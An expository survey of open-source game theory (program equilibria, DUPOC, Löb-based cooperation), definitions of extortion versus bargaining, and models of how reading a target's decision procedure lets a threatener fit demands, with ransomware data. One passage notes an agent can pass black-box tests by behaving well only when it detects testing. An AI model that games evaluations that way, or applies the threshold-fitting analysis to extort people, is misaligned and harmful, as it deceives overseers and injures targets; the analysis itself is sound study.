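# Readable decision procedures and extortion: what an agent risks when others can read how it decides

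## Games between agents that can read each other

An agent is readable if others can inspect or reliably predict its decision procedure before they act. Examples include a trading program with public source code, a language model whose weights anyone can download, and a shop that posts its refund policy and keeps to it. Others have a reason to trust a readable agent because they can check beforehand that it will keep its side of a bargain. They can also work out which demands it will accept and which threats will change its behavior.

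Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, provides the tools for studying agents that can read each other. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) notes that most of the theory developed around people, or firms and countries run by people. Such players cannot read each other's decision procedures directly, but software agents sometimes can. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) calls the study of agents that do so open-source game theory, and counts human institutions with public bylaws among these agents.

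### The Prisoner's Dilemma

A game consists of a set of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. The payoff is a number that measures how good the outcome is for that player, counting everything the player cares about.

The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had colleagues play it a hundred times in a row in early 1950, and Albert Tucker later added the story about prison sentences for an audience of psychologists, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, gives it a setting closer to the present subject. Two programmers each decide whether to open some private disk space to public use. Each gains if both do so, but each would most like to use the other's space while keeping their own closed. Opening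 the space is "cooperating" and keeping it closed is "defecting". With the traditional payoffs, which Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, also use, the game looks like this (Row's payoff comes first in each cell):

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best response is the action that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others do. If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting is Row's best response either way, and the same holds for Column because the game is symmetric. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions in which everyone plays a best response to everyone else, so nobody gains by changing only their own action. The only Nash equilibrium here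 is mutual defection, which gives each player 1, although both would prefer the 3 they would each get from mutual cooperation.

A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff to which the others can hold that player when the player responds as well as possible. If Column cooperates with probability q in the Prisoner's Dilemma, Row expects 3q from cooperating and 5q + (1 − q) = 1 + 4q from defecting. Defecting is better at every q, so Row's best reply gives 1 + 4q, which Column minimizes by setting q to zero. Row's minimax payoff is therefore 1, and so is Column's. Tennenholtz calls this number the player's "threat point". It equals the Nash payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but not in games in general.

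### Programs in place of actions

In a program game, each player submits a computer program instead of choosing an action. Each program reads the text of the others and outputs an action, and the players receive the payoffs that the original game assigns to those actions. Tennenholtz built the idea on John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the program game, meaning that no player gains by replacing only its own program. The players still play the original game only once, so they have no reputation to protect and no later round in which to retaliate.

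CooperateBot is a program that ignores its input and cooperates. Two CooperateBots earn 3 each, but this is not an equilibrium, because either player can switch to DefectBot, which always defects, and collect 5 while the other drops to 0. Publishing the code makes CooperateBot more vulnerable, because an opponent who has read it knows for certain that defection will go unanswered. Two DefectBots form a program equilibrium and earn 1 each, as in the ordinary game.

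Tennenholtz's program, a copy-checker, compares the other program's text with its own, cooperates if the two are identical, and defects otherwise. When both players submit it, both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. If one player submits anything else, the other player's copy-checker defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching programs alone, so two copy-checkers are a program equilibrium, and mutual cooperation is stable even in a game played once.

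Copy-checkers are fragile because they compare text and ignore behaviour. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) observes that two copy-checkers will defect against each other after one irrelevant change, such as an added comment, or if one is written in C++ and the other in Python. A designer can patch this with a list of approved texts, but someone has to draw up the list by hand. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) trace the copy-checker to work by J. V. Howard and Preston McAfee in the 1980s, and compare a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques.

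### DUPOC

Critch, Dennis and Russell study a program that tests behaviour, which they call DUPOC, for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation". Its author fixes a maximum proof length of k characters. Given an opponent's code, DUPOC checks whether any string up to that length is a valid formal proof that the opponent cooperates with DUPOC. It cooperates if it finds such a proof and defects otherwise.

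CooperateBot's code outputs "cooperate" on any input, so a proof that it cooperates is easy to write. DUPOC finds the proof and cooperates, unless k is too small to allow a proof of that length, in which case it defects. DefectBot always defects, so no valid proof that it cooperates exists at any length, and both programs defect.

Critch and colleagues prove (as their Proposition 3.2) that no opponent ever exploits DUPOC, meaning that DUPOC never cooperates while the other side defects. The argument takes a few lines. DUPOC's code contains a single instruction to cooperate, and the program reaches it only after finding a proof that the opponent cooperates with it. A sound proof system proves only true statements. So whenever DUPOC cooperates, the opponent really does cooperate, and the outcome that would pay DUPOC 0 cannot occur. Nothing in the argument depends on the opponent's good will.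 Its author may have studied DUPOC for years and written the most misleading code imaginable. The guarantee does rest on the soundness of the proof checker, and on the code that DUPOC reads being the code that then plays. (Critch and colleagues also study the mirror image, CUPOD, which cooperates unless it proves defection and has no such guarantee.)

Under the general definition from Barasz and colleagues, an agent X is unexploitable if no agent Y defects against X while X cooperates with Y. The copy-checker also meets this definition. The term is narrower here than in ordinary speech because it rules out only the outcome in which X cooperates and Y defects. An unexploitable agent may still get a bad price in a negotiation or give in to a threat.

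Two copies of DUPOC cooperate with each other when k is large enough. The result is hard to see because each program cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will cooperate. Neither has an instruction to go first, so it looks as if both searches must fail. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty over several talks to predict the outcome, and around 95 per cent predicted defection.

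The reason is Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic. Let p be the statement "the two copies cooperate". If a proof of p within the length limit exists, both programs find it and cooperate, which makes p true. The proof system can prove this conditional, "if p has a short proof, then p", because it follows directly from the programs' code. Löb's theorem says that whenever a system can prove "if p is provable, then p", it can prove p. Critch proved a version for proofs of limited length, which DUPOC needs because its search is limited. For large k, a proof of p fits within the limit, so both programs find it and cooperate. The proof avoids an endless regress of programs reasoning about programs by using a sentence that refers to itself, roughly "if the agents verify this sentence, they will cooperate".

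Two DUPOCs also form a program equilibrium. Each player earns 3, and a player who switches to another program cannot earn the 5, because DUPOC does not cooperate with defectors. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, have since rebuilt these results in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Critch showed that DUPOC, unlike the copy-checker, cooperates with a wide class of programs that reward provable cooperation, whoever wrote them and in whatever language.

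This tolerance has limits, because DUPOC defects against a cooperative opponent if the opponent's code is too complex for its search to find a proof of cooperation. Searching through all strings for a proof also takes time that grows exponentially with the proof's length. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) points out that if the opponent is a large neural network, it may be impossible to prove anything useful about its output.

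DUPOC also cooperates with CooperateBot, which Barasz and colleagues consider a fault. For players with unlimited computing power, they designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent cooperates with it and defects against DefectBot. PrudentBot cooperates with its own copies and with an unbounded version of DUPOC, but it defects against CooperateBot and gets the full payoff of 5. So an agent known to cooperate with everybody can lose even to programs designed for cooperation.

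### The folk theorem

Readable programs can sustain many outcomes besides cooperation at 3 each. Tennenholtz proved that the payoffs available in program equilibria are exactly the feasible ones that give every player at least their minimax payoff. Payoffs are feasible if the players can produce them through some choice of actions, with each player free to randomise independently of the others. Game theorists call this a folk theorem, after similar results about games that the same players repeat many times.

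The proof generalises the copy-checker. All players submit the same text, which lists an action for each player and a punishment for each player, meaning the actions by which the others hold that player to the minimax payoff. Each program compares the other texts with its own. If they all match, it plays its listed action. If player i's text differs, everyone else carries out the punishment for player i. A player who deviates gets no more than the minimax payoff, so nobody gains by deviating. With two players, an outcome that gives a player less than the minimax payoff can't be an equilibrium, because that player can always submit a program that ignores its input and plays whatever secures that payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that program is DefectBot.

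In a three-player game from Cooper and colleagues, cooperation between two players depends on the third being ready to punish. Players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives everybody 3, or defect, which gives the defector 8 and the others nothing. Player 1 can leave them alone or take 3 from one of them and give it to the other. If Players 2 and 3 cooperate and Player 1 leaves them alone, everyone gets 6. Player 2 would get 11 by defecting alone, and would still get 8 if Player 3 responded by defecting too. Player 2 gets less than 6 only if Player 1 also takes 3 away, which leaves Player 2 with the minimax payoff of 5. The threat of this punishment makes the outcome with 6 for everyone a program equilibrium.

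The theorem does not require outcomes to be fair. In the same two-player table, suppose a text tells Row always to cooperate and Column to cooperate with probability 0.4. Row expects 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, and Column expects 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 5 = 4.2. Both numbers exceed 1, so this too is a program equilibrium. Row accepts 1.2 because any other program would bring at most 1. A demand backed by a threat can have the same structure. Later papers have extended the theorem, including *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, in which payoffs shrink as a program uses more computing time.

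### Kinds of readability

Program games assume that each side can read the exact program the other will run. Most real agents are less fully readable, and which of the results above still hold for them depends on what others can read.

An agent's source code determines everything it will do, but the reader still has to work out what that is. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) uses this to distinguish program games, where the programs must draw their own conclusions from the code, from its own setting, where players run a simulation together and observe behaviour directly. A neural network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, determine its behaviour about as fully as source code does, but a person learns very little by looking at them. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner contrast these opaque weights with submitted code, which people can inspect, test and in some cases formally verify.

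Anyone who holds a model's weights can run it, and that is often enough. A simulation shows what the agent does on a given input, though not why. If two agents simulate each other, however, each run starts another inside it and the process never ends. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) avoids this with a program that is also sturdier than one that checks whether its opponent is a copy. With a small probability, the program cooperates outright. Otherwise it simulates the opponent playing against it and cooperates only if the simulated opponent does. Sooner or later one of the nested runs cooperates outright, and the simulations finish. Cooper and colleagues value this approach because it is easy to implement and works on opponents that nobody can interpret.

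A published rule, such as a company's bylaws or a stated refusal to pay ransoms, is usually short and clear, but others can rely on it only as far as they have evidence that the agent follows it. A track record consists of things the agent actually did, but it covers only the situations that have come up, and the agent may act differently with a new opponent or higher stakes.

Sometimes only one agent can read the other. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, one player can give up some utility to simulate the other and learn what it will do. The paper compares this to a game in which a player makes a credible commitment, except that here the simulating player decides whether to give up utility so that the other can commit. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) describes several older, related models. In games with espionage, a player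 gives up utility to get a signal, possibly wrong, about the opponent's choice. In games with "translucent" players, the other player may notice if a player departs from an intended action. An agent that randomises can also be partly readable, when everyone knows its probabilities but nobody can see the result of the draw.

Duclaux and colleagues give a general model of partial reading, in which a program receives a belief about its opponent, expressed as probabilities over the programs it might be facing. A cautious version of DUPOC cooperates if enough of that probability falls on programs that provably cooperate. Suppose the threshold is 80 per cent, and the belief puts 90 per cent on a provable cooperator and 10 per cent on DefectBot. The program cooperates. If the opponent is in fact DefectBot, the program gets 0, so the guarantee of Proposition 3.2 no longer holds.

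They also identify when partial reading achieves nothing. If each player can always swap its program for one that looks the same to the opponent and takes any action the player likes, the pure equilibria of the program game have the same outcomes as the pure Nash equilibria of the ordinary game. Mutual defection is then again the only pure equilibrium outcome of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Black-box testing has this problem whenever the agent can tell a test from the real thing, because it can then behave well on every test input and do as it pleases elsewhere.

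The last difference is timing. In a program game the players commit to their programs first, and only the programs read each other. If a player reads the opponent's program first, they can tailor their own to it, as the language models do in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's repeated games, where each sees the opponent's code from the previous round. In a program equilibrium this gains the player nothing, because by definition each program is already a best reply to the other. Someone who has read DUPOC still cannot get more than 3 from it, whereas someone who has read CooperateBot can get 5. Going second is not always better, though. If Column commits to the lopsided text described above and Row reads it before choosing, Row can submit the same text and expect 1.2, or submit something else and get at most 1.

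## Exploitation, extortion, bargaining and retaliation

DUPOC is safe from narrow exploitation, the outcome in which one side cooperates while the other defects. That notion applies only to games in which some action counts as cooperating, but an agent can also lose out in other games when others read its code. Suppose a purchasing program buys any part priced below $500. A seller who would otherwise have asked $400 reads the code and asks $499. The program still prefers the part to the money and nobody has defected, but its owner pays $99 more because the seller could read the code. This is exploitation in the wider sense, in which someone gains from an agent's decision rule at that agent's expense.

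Extortion means demanding something under threat of a harm that the threatener would otherwise have no reason to inflict. The seller made no threat, so this was not extortion. A mugger extorts money from a stranger without having learned anything about how the stranger decides. If a criminal group attacks a company because the company has published a policy of paying ransoms, the group both extorts and exploits it.

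### Alice's button

Tobias Baumann gives an example of extortion in *Factors of extortion scenarios*. Alice and Bob each own $10,000 and value every dollar equally. Alice can press a button that wipes out everything Bob owns, but pressing it costs her $500. She demands $1,000 from him for not pressing it.

| | Alice ends with | Bob ends with |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice makes no threat** | $10,000 | $10,000 |
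| **Bob pays** | $11,000 | $9,000 |
| **Bob refuses and Alice presses the button** | $9,500 | $0 |

If Bob refuses and Alice does not carry out her threat, both still have $10,000. The quantities that matter are the harm to Bob ($10,000), Alice's cost of carrying out the threat ($500), and the size of the demand ($1,000). The demand need not be for money. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026), Alice threatens an AI agent that makes decisions for Bob, and her aim can be to push Bob out of a market.

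Baumann argues that extortion works well only if three conditions hold to a sufficient degree. He offers them as heuristics, without a sharp cut-off.

1. The threatener can gain much more than she can lose. Alice stands to gain $1,000 or lose $500. If she always presses the button after a refusal, her threat pays on average when Bob's chance of paying is above one third. If pressing cost her $4,000, she would need a chance above 80 per cent.
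2. The target can gain little by refusing, compared with what he can lose. Measured against paying, Bob gains $1,000 by refusing if Alice backs down, and loses $9,000 if she doesn't. Refusing is better for him only if he puts the chance that she will press the button below 10 per cent.
3. The threat hurts the target much more than the threatener. Here the ratio is 20 to 1. Without such a gap, no demand can satisfy both of the other conditions. If pressing the button also cost Alice $10,000, a demand for $1,000 would risk ten times what it could bring in. A demand for $9,000 would improve her odds, but Bob would then have $9,000 to gain by refusing and only $1,000 to lose.

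A counter-threat from Bob would work through the same quantities, mainly by raising Alice's cost.

The table leaves out what other people learn. Baumann points out that giving in may cost Bob far more than $1,000 if it encourages others to threaten him. Alice may gain a reputation for ruthlessness, or lose future trade with Bob and anyone who hears about it. These effects belong in the payoffs, although they are hard to quantify.

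Bob has reason to doubt Alice's threat, since pressing the button after he refuses would cost her $500 and bring her nothing. Elhauge (2016), in *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings*, a law article on when threats invalidate an agreement, lists several reasons why such a threat can still be credible. The threatener may want people to believe her next threat, may fear losing face, or may have bound herself in advance. She may also be able to do the harm in stages, so that giving in is the victim's best choice at each stage. If the harm is great, even a small chance that she will carry out the threat can be enough. For example, a 1 per cent chance that a gunman will fire would persuade most people to sign a contract.

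### The same payoffs as a sale

If we compare only the last two rows of the table, Alice is $1,500 better off if Bob pays than if she presses the button, and Bob is $9,000 better off. Both gain from a deal, and they could haggle over the price. Baumann concludes that extortion has the same payoff structure as bargaining over gains from trade.

An honest sale can produce the same two rows of payoffs as extortion. Suppose Alice has $9,500 and a spare part she has no use for. Bob has a machine that is worth $10,500 with the part and nothing without it. Alice offers him the part for $1,500. If Bob buys it, Alice ends with $11,000 and Bob with $9,000. If he refuses, Alice ends with $9,500 and Bob with nothing.

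The difference lies in what happens if Alice can't make any proposal. Without the sale Bob has nothing, whereas without the threat he has $10,000. To tell the two cases apart, one needs a baseline, an account of what would have happened otherwise. Baumann suggests that the default is what each agent would have done if it were just maximising its own utility, and he defines three terms by it:

- In positive-sum trade, the agents change their actions in a way that leaves both better off than the default.
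- In extortion, one agent threatens an action that would leave the other worse off than the default, unless it gets something. Carrying out the threat usually hurts the threatener too, or at least brings no gain.
- Retaliation also hurts both sides, but the agent does it only in response to an uncooperative or harmful act.

In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move retaliates by answering each defection with a defection.

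By these definitions, the lopsided program equilibrium from the previous section is a very one-sided bargain but not extortion. Row accepts 1.2 because Column's program will otherwise defect, but a Column who cared only about her own payoff would defect anyway. Row's baseline is therefore 1, and the deal improves on it by 0.2. Column may well be exploiting what she knows about Row's program.

Baumann observes that giving in to extortion encourages others to extort you, while a successful bargain encourages others to trade with you. It therefore helps a readable agent to ask whether it would be better off if everyone knew that it refuses proposals of a given kind. If Alice knows that Bob refuses all threats, she has no reason to make one, and he keeps his $10,000. If she knows that he never buys spare parts, he ends up with nothing. The test assumes that Alice learns of the refusal in time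 and responds to it. If she presses the button regardless, Bob loses everything by refusing.

### Rival baselines

The forum post *extortion and trade negotiations* models the problem with payoff orderings that take the default outcome as given. The victim's surrender has to be the threatener's best outcome and worse than the default for the victim, and carrying out the threat has to leave the threatener worse off. Alice's threat meets these conditions. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about how to identify the default outcome.

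One candidate is what the recipient expected before the proposal. A course handout on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, *Coercion* (2026), gives his counterexample of a merchant who raises prices. Customers are worse off than they expected, but the merchant has only made them a poorer offer. Frankfurt instead asks how the recipient would have fared if the proposer had never intervened.

As Elhauge reports it, the philosopher Robert Nozick held that a threat makes the recipient worse off than the "expected" course of events, a term that covers both what would predictably happen and what morality requires. Elhauge wants to drop the moral part. He calls a threat contrived if the threatened act would not have happened had no threat been possible, and otherwise calls it an uncontrived warning. Suppose a supplier is going to break a contract anyway, however wrong that may be. If the law stops the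 supplier from saying so and renegotiating, the breach happens and both sides lose the chance of a deal they would have preferred. The argument is strong for a single encounter in which the act would happen anyway. It is weaker if people develop bad habits because warnings about them are profitable, although Elhauge would call the threat contrived whenever the threatened act depended on that motive.

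The timing of the baseline matters too. Thomas Schelling, the economist who wrote *The Strategy of Conflict*, classed a statement as a warning if, just before making it, the speaker already had an interest in acting. Suppose Alice deposits $2,000 with a third party and forfeits it unless she presses the button whenever Bob refuses. Pressing when he refuses is now in her interest, so on Schelling's baseline she is only warning Bob. Elhauge uses an earlier baseline and still counts her threat as contrived, because she would never have made the deposit if she had been unable to threaten anyone. His baseline suits readable agents better. A programmer can write the willingness to carry out a threat into the code from the start, and Schelling's baseline would class every threat from such a program as a warning.

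### Four hard cases

Strikes are hard to classify on any of these baselines. Suppose workers announce that they will stop work until their wages go up. Measured against what the employer expected, this is a threat, because the employer expected them to carry on. On Elhauge's baseline, workers who would otherwise leave for better-paid jobs are giving a warning, and a raise may suit both sides. Workers who would have stayed at the old wage are giving up pay only to force a raise, so their threat is contrived. On a moral baseline, it depends on whether they owe the employer their labour, which they may during a contract but not after it expires. The counterfactual test also catches a good deal of ordinary haggling, such as a shopkeeper who walks away from a price that would still have brought a profit. Elhauge's account of contract law also requires that carrying out the threat would leave the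 victim significantly worse off, which excludes many such cases. In a one-off negotiation between two parties who have nobody else to deal with, the line between hard bargaining and extortion remains unclear.

Suppose Carla demands that Dan settle a $10,000 claim, and going to court would cost her $3,000. If she has an even chance of winning, her expected award is $5,000, so she would sue even if settlement were impossible. Her demand is then a warning, and a settlement saves both sides the cost of a trial. If her chance is one in ten, her expected award is only $1,000, and she would sue only in the hope that Dan pays her to drop the case. Her demand can be worded identically in both cases. To tell them apart, Dan has to estimate what she would do if he could not settle, which is hard to observe in a person. A plaintiff whose program Dan could read would be easier to check, because he could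 run the program on a version of the case in which no settlement is possible.

Baumann himself discusses laws that punish people for failing to help in an emergency. By default, a pure egoist would walk past someone who is drowning. The state threatens to punish the egoist only to get people to help, so under a literal reading of the definition it is extorting a rescue. But most people are better off with the law than without it. Baumann suggests that the relevant test may be whether a practice harms or benefits the average agent, compared with a world that lacks it. He also notes that the law can be described as a trade. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* explain why someone might want to be subject to criminal law. Other people can deal with that person more freely because they know the law will deter him or her from doing harm. A readable agent gets the same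 benefit from a penalty that everyone can see it faces.

Without such a law, a passer-by could demand an exorbitant price for an easy rescue. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, if the drowning person has no right to be saved, this is not a threat on a baseline of rights. Elhauge's question leads to the odd result that a kind person who would have helped for free but sees a chance to charge is making a contrived threat, while a callous person who would have walked on is making an offer. Frankfurt avoids this by counting a refusal to help as a threat when the other person can't get the help elsewhere, needs it to avoid serious harm, and faces an unfair price. But someone then has to decide which prices are unfair.

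Suppose a factory that pollutes a river asks the town downstream to pay it to stop. If polluting is the cheapest way to run the plant, the pollution is the default and the payment is a trade. If the town has a right to clean water, the same request is a threat relative to a moral baseline. It is also extortion on Baumann's definition if the owner switched to a dirtier process in order to collect the payment. Once the town has shown that it pays, other factories have a reason to start polluting in order to be paid, and their demands are contrived even if the first one was not. A town that publishes a rule of paying whenever the payment is smaller than the damage gives them that reason from the start.

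### Extortion by promise of payment

In all these cases the proposer threatens to do something unpleasant. Ramírez, Nagel and colleagues (2025), in *Non-coercive extortion in game theory*, describe a scheme in which the threat is a promise to give somebody money. Their example uses a game in which the players have no conflict (Row's payoff comes first):

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 4, 4 | 8, 6 |
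| **Bottom** | 6, 8 | 10, 10 |

Bottom is always better for Row and Right is always better for Column, so they play those and each gets 10. An outsider then makes a binding announcement to Row that unless Row pays the outsider 2, the outsider will give Column 3 whenever Column plays Left. With that bonus, Column gets 7 from Left and 6 from Right if Row plays Top, and 11 from Left and 10 from Right if Row plays Bottom. Column would therefore switch to Left, and Row would get 6 instead of 10. Row does better to pay the 2 and keep 8, so the outsider collects the fee and never pays the bonus. The threat works in this game with any fee below 4 and any promised bonus above 2.

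The scheme needs a game with exactly one pure equilibrium, and a bonus large enough to replace it with another that is worse for the target. Ramírez and colleagues calculate that 56.25 per cent of all games with two players and two actions each are vulnerable. In these games, at least one player gets their best possible outcome in equilibrium and can therefore be made worse off. The Prisoner's Dilemma is not vulnerable, because its equilibrium gives each player only 1, and an outsider who paid Column to cooperate would make Row better off.

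Sometimes the outsider can extort the victim by threatening to pay them. In a variant of the game, Left gives Column 6 rather than 4 when Row plays Top, and all other payoffs stay the same. The outsider demands 2 from Row and promises to pay Row 3 for playing Top if Row refuses. With that payment, Top is Row's better action whatever Column does. Column foresees this and plays Left, so Row gets 4 + 3 = 7 instead of 10. Row therefore does better to pay the 2 and keep 8. About 17 per cent of the games are vulnerable to this version, which also appears in the earlier paper *Game Manipulators* (2023).

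The word "extortion" fits because the outsider would have no reason to pay anyone a bonus except to collect the fee, and paying the bonus would cost the outsider money and leave Row worse off than if the outsider had never appeared. "Non-coercive" is more doubtful. Ramírez and colleagues use it because the outsider commits to a reward, not a punishment. That accurately describes the means, but on both Frankfurt's baseline and Elhauge's, Row faces a threat just as Bob does.

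The outsider's threat is much weaker than Alice's, though. In the first example, the outsider demands 2 and threatens an action that would make Row lose 4 and the outsider lose 3. The outsider therefore risks more than the fee is worth, and the harm to Row is only a third larger than the outsider's own loss. Compared with paying, refusing leaves Row 2 better off if the outsider backs down and 2 worse off if not. Row should therefore pay only if the chance that the outsider will follow through is above one half, whereas 10 per cent was enough for Bob. The scheme therefore depends on a binding promise. It also depends on the outsider being able to predict how both players will respond, and Ramírez and colleagues assume that everyone is self-interested and knows that the others are rational. They see the greatest danger on public blockchains, where outsiders can watch the games that software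 agents play and can make the promise binding with smart contracts, which are programs that carry out their terms automatically.

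## Setting a demand at the target's readable concession threshold

Alice asked Bob for $1,000 when he stood to lose $10,000. He might have paid $3,000 or refused anything above $200. A target's concession threshold is the largest demand it will give in to under a given threat, and Alice had to guess Bob's. If Bob were a program whose code approves payments of up to $2,750, she could read the code and ask for exactly that amount.

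### Blind and fitted demands

A simple model shows how much a threatener gains from knowing a target's threshold. Suppose a threatener faces many targets whose thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1,000. Each target pays if the demand is no higher than its threshold and otherwise refuses. After a refusal, the threatener always carries out the threat, and doing so costs the threatener 100.

A blind threatener knows the spread but not the individual thresholds, and so makes the same demand, d, of everyone. A target pays with probability 1 − d/1000 and refuses with probability d/1000, so the expected gain is

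d(1 − d/1000) − 100(d/1000) = 0.9d − d²/1000.

This is highest at d = 450, where it is 202.5. Since 45 per cent of targets have thresholds below 450, the threatener carries out 45 per cent of the threats. A reader knows each target's threshold and demands exactly that amount. Every target pays, so the average gain is 500 and the reader never carries out a threat.

The effect on targets depends on how much harm they would suffer by refusing. The simplest assumption is that a target's concession threshold equals this harm, as it would if the target just chose the smaller loss.

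| Average per target | Blind threatener | Reader |
|---|---|---|
| Threatener's gain | 202.5 | 500 |
| Target's loss | 348.75 | 500 |
| Value destroyed | 146.25 | 0 |
| Share of threats carried out | 45% | 0% |

Under the blind threatener, 55 per cent of targets pay 450, and the rest suffer harm averaging 225. A target with a threshold below 450 loses the same amount to a reader, but it pays the reader instead of suffering harm. A target with a higher threshold loses more to a reader, because it can no longer pay only 450. Reading therefore replaces destruction with transfers, and on this assumption no target benefits.

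Some targets do benefit from being readable if their thresholds are well below the harm, perhaps because they refuse on principle or want to discourage other threateners. If the harm is always three times the threshold, the average target loses 551.25 to a threatener who can't read the threshold and still only 500 to one who can.

### The cost of making a threat

So far, making a threat has cost nothing. In practice a threatener may have to break into a network, research the target or find a way to make the threat binding. Suppose this costs 300, whether or not the target gives in. The blind threatener's best demand now loses 97.5 on average, so no blind threat is worth making. The reader still profits from every target with a threshold above 300. These targets make up 70 per cent of the total and pay 650 on average, so the average loss across all targets is 455, compared with nothing if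 the threatener were blind. The reader keeps 245 of that, and the other 210 covers the cost of the threats.

Whether reading hurts targets thus depends heavily on what would have happened without it. Reading prevents some destruction if the threatener would have attacked anyway, but it removes a protection if the cost of attacking was keeping the threatener away. Blind threats become unprofitable once the fixed cost passes 202.5, whereas a threatener who can read targets can find profitable ones until the cost reaches 1,000.

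The outcome also depends on whether the threatener can read the target before spending the 300. A hacker may find the relevant documents only after breaking in. Attacking everyone and reading afterwards earns 500 − 300 = 200 per target on average, so the hacker attacks everyone and the average target loses 500. Targets with thresholds below 300 escape only if the threatener can tell from outside that attacking them would lose money, which is one reason some governments announce that they never pay ransoms.

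The cost of carrying out a threat matters much less to a reader than to a blind threatener. If it rises from 100 to 500, the blind threatener's best demand falls to 250 and the expected gain to 62.5, but the reader still gains 500. Counter-threats are therefore a weaker defence against readers. In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Baumann gives Bob a button that destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own. If Bob is certain to press it after Alice presses hers, carrying out her threat costs her $2,500 instead of $500. This should make Alice more careful if she is blind. If she has read that Bob will pay, she expects neither button to be pressed, so Bob's button deters her only if it makes her own threat less believable. Baumann also mentions punishing people for making threats, even if they don't carry them out. This adds to the fixed cost, which readers do bear.

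### Choosing how much harm to threaten

Alice has only one button, but many threateners can choose how much harm to threaten. A threatener who can read the target's decision procedure can see how the concession threshold changes with the harm and pick the harm that is easiest to inflict and still makes the target concede.

Suppose a program's code makes it concede up to half the harm it faces, but never more than 400. Preparing a threat costs the threatener a tenth of the threatened harm. With a threat of 600, the threatener can demand 300 and spends 60, for a profit of 240. With a threat of 800, it can demand 400 and spends 80, for a profit of 320. A larger threat costs more and brings in no more, so a threatener who can read the code threatens 800. One who had to guess would probably threaten too little and get less money, or threaten too much and spend more than necessary.

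Without the cap, the threshold would keep rising with the harm, so the threatener would gain 0.4 for every unit of harm it threatened and would threaten as much as possible. Its own losses from carrying out the threat would do little to deter it, since it would expect the target to give in. If the threatener were mistaken, the target would suffer the larger harm.

A threshold that shifts with the threat also makes past behaviour a poor guide. Someone who knows only that the program once paid 300 can't tell whether it would have paid more under a bigger threat, but someone who has read its code can.

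### Estimated thresholds

Most readers of a decision procedure will have only an estimate of the concession threshold. Suppose the threatener estimates one target's threshold at 500, and the true threshold is equally likely to be anywhere within some margin of that. As before, making a threat is free and carrying out a refused one costs 100.

| Margin of error | Best demand | Chance of refusal | Expected gain |
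|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 0% | 500 |
| ±100 | 400 | 0% | 400 |
| ±200 | 300 | 0% | 300 |
| ±300 | 350 | 25% | 237.5 |
| ±500 | 450 | 45% | 202.5 |

With a small margin, the threatener does best to demand the lowest value the threshold could have, because the target would refuse a demand equal to the estimate half the time. The target then keeps a little money, and the threatener never has to carry out the threat. With a wide margin, the lowest possible threshold is so low that a riskier demand pays better, and the threatener again has to carry out some threats. The last row shows the blind threatener, who knows only that the threshold lies between 0 and 1,000. If each threat costs 300 to make, this target is worth threatening only when the margin is below 200. If a target pays only with a set probability, some of this uncertainty remains even for a threatener who has read its code perfectly.

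### Evidence from ransomware

Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that attackers can sell the key. It offers a rough field test of the model because attackers make many similar threats and, once inside a victim's network, can often read its financial records and insurance policy.

Hernandez-Castro, Cartwright and Cartwright (2020), in *An economic analysis of ransomware and its welfare consequences*, estimated what a blind attacker should charge. They asked 149 people at the University of Kent how much they would pay to recover their files and how much compensation they would want for losing them. Based on the compensation answers, the most profitable single ransom was about £950. Only about 10 per cent of victims would pay it, but it would earn £99 per victim, while a £150 ransom that over 40 per cent would pay would earn about £60. A few people valued their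 files very highly, so the best blind demand met far more refusals than in the uniform model. The answers were hypothetical, and people said they would pay much less than the compensation they wanted, so the exact amounts matter less than the overall pattern.

They then supposed that attackers could tell which victims valued their files at more than £500. Charging the others about £100 would raise revenue by around a third. More victims would get their files back, cutting victims' average loss by £30 to £50, but the researchers expected the criminals' extra profit to exceed the victims' gain. Some attackers already sort victims this way. The group behind the Shade ransomware spied on victims' finances before choosing a ransom, and GandCrab set its price by the types of files it found.

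Hack and Wu (2021) made the best-known claim that attackers can read thresholds. In *"We wait, because we know you." Inside the ransomware negotiation economics*, they studied more than 700 negotiations and concluded that attackers knew before the talks began how much victims would pay. Among 32 paying victims whose revenue Hack and Wu knew, the median ransom was about 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for companies earning at least $100 million, and about 1.1 per cent for smaller ones. But individual ransoms ranged from about 0.04 to 7.8 per cent of revenue, which is too wide a range for revenue alone to reveal a threshold. Only 17 per cent of the 681 victims in their larger dataset paid, whereas attackers who knew each victim's threshold would have met few refusals from those willing to pay something.

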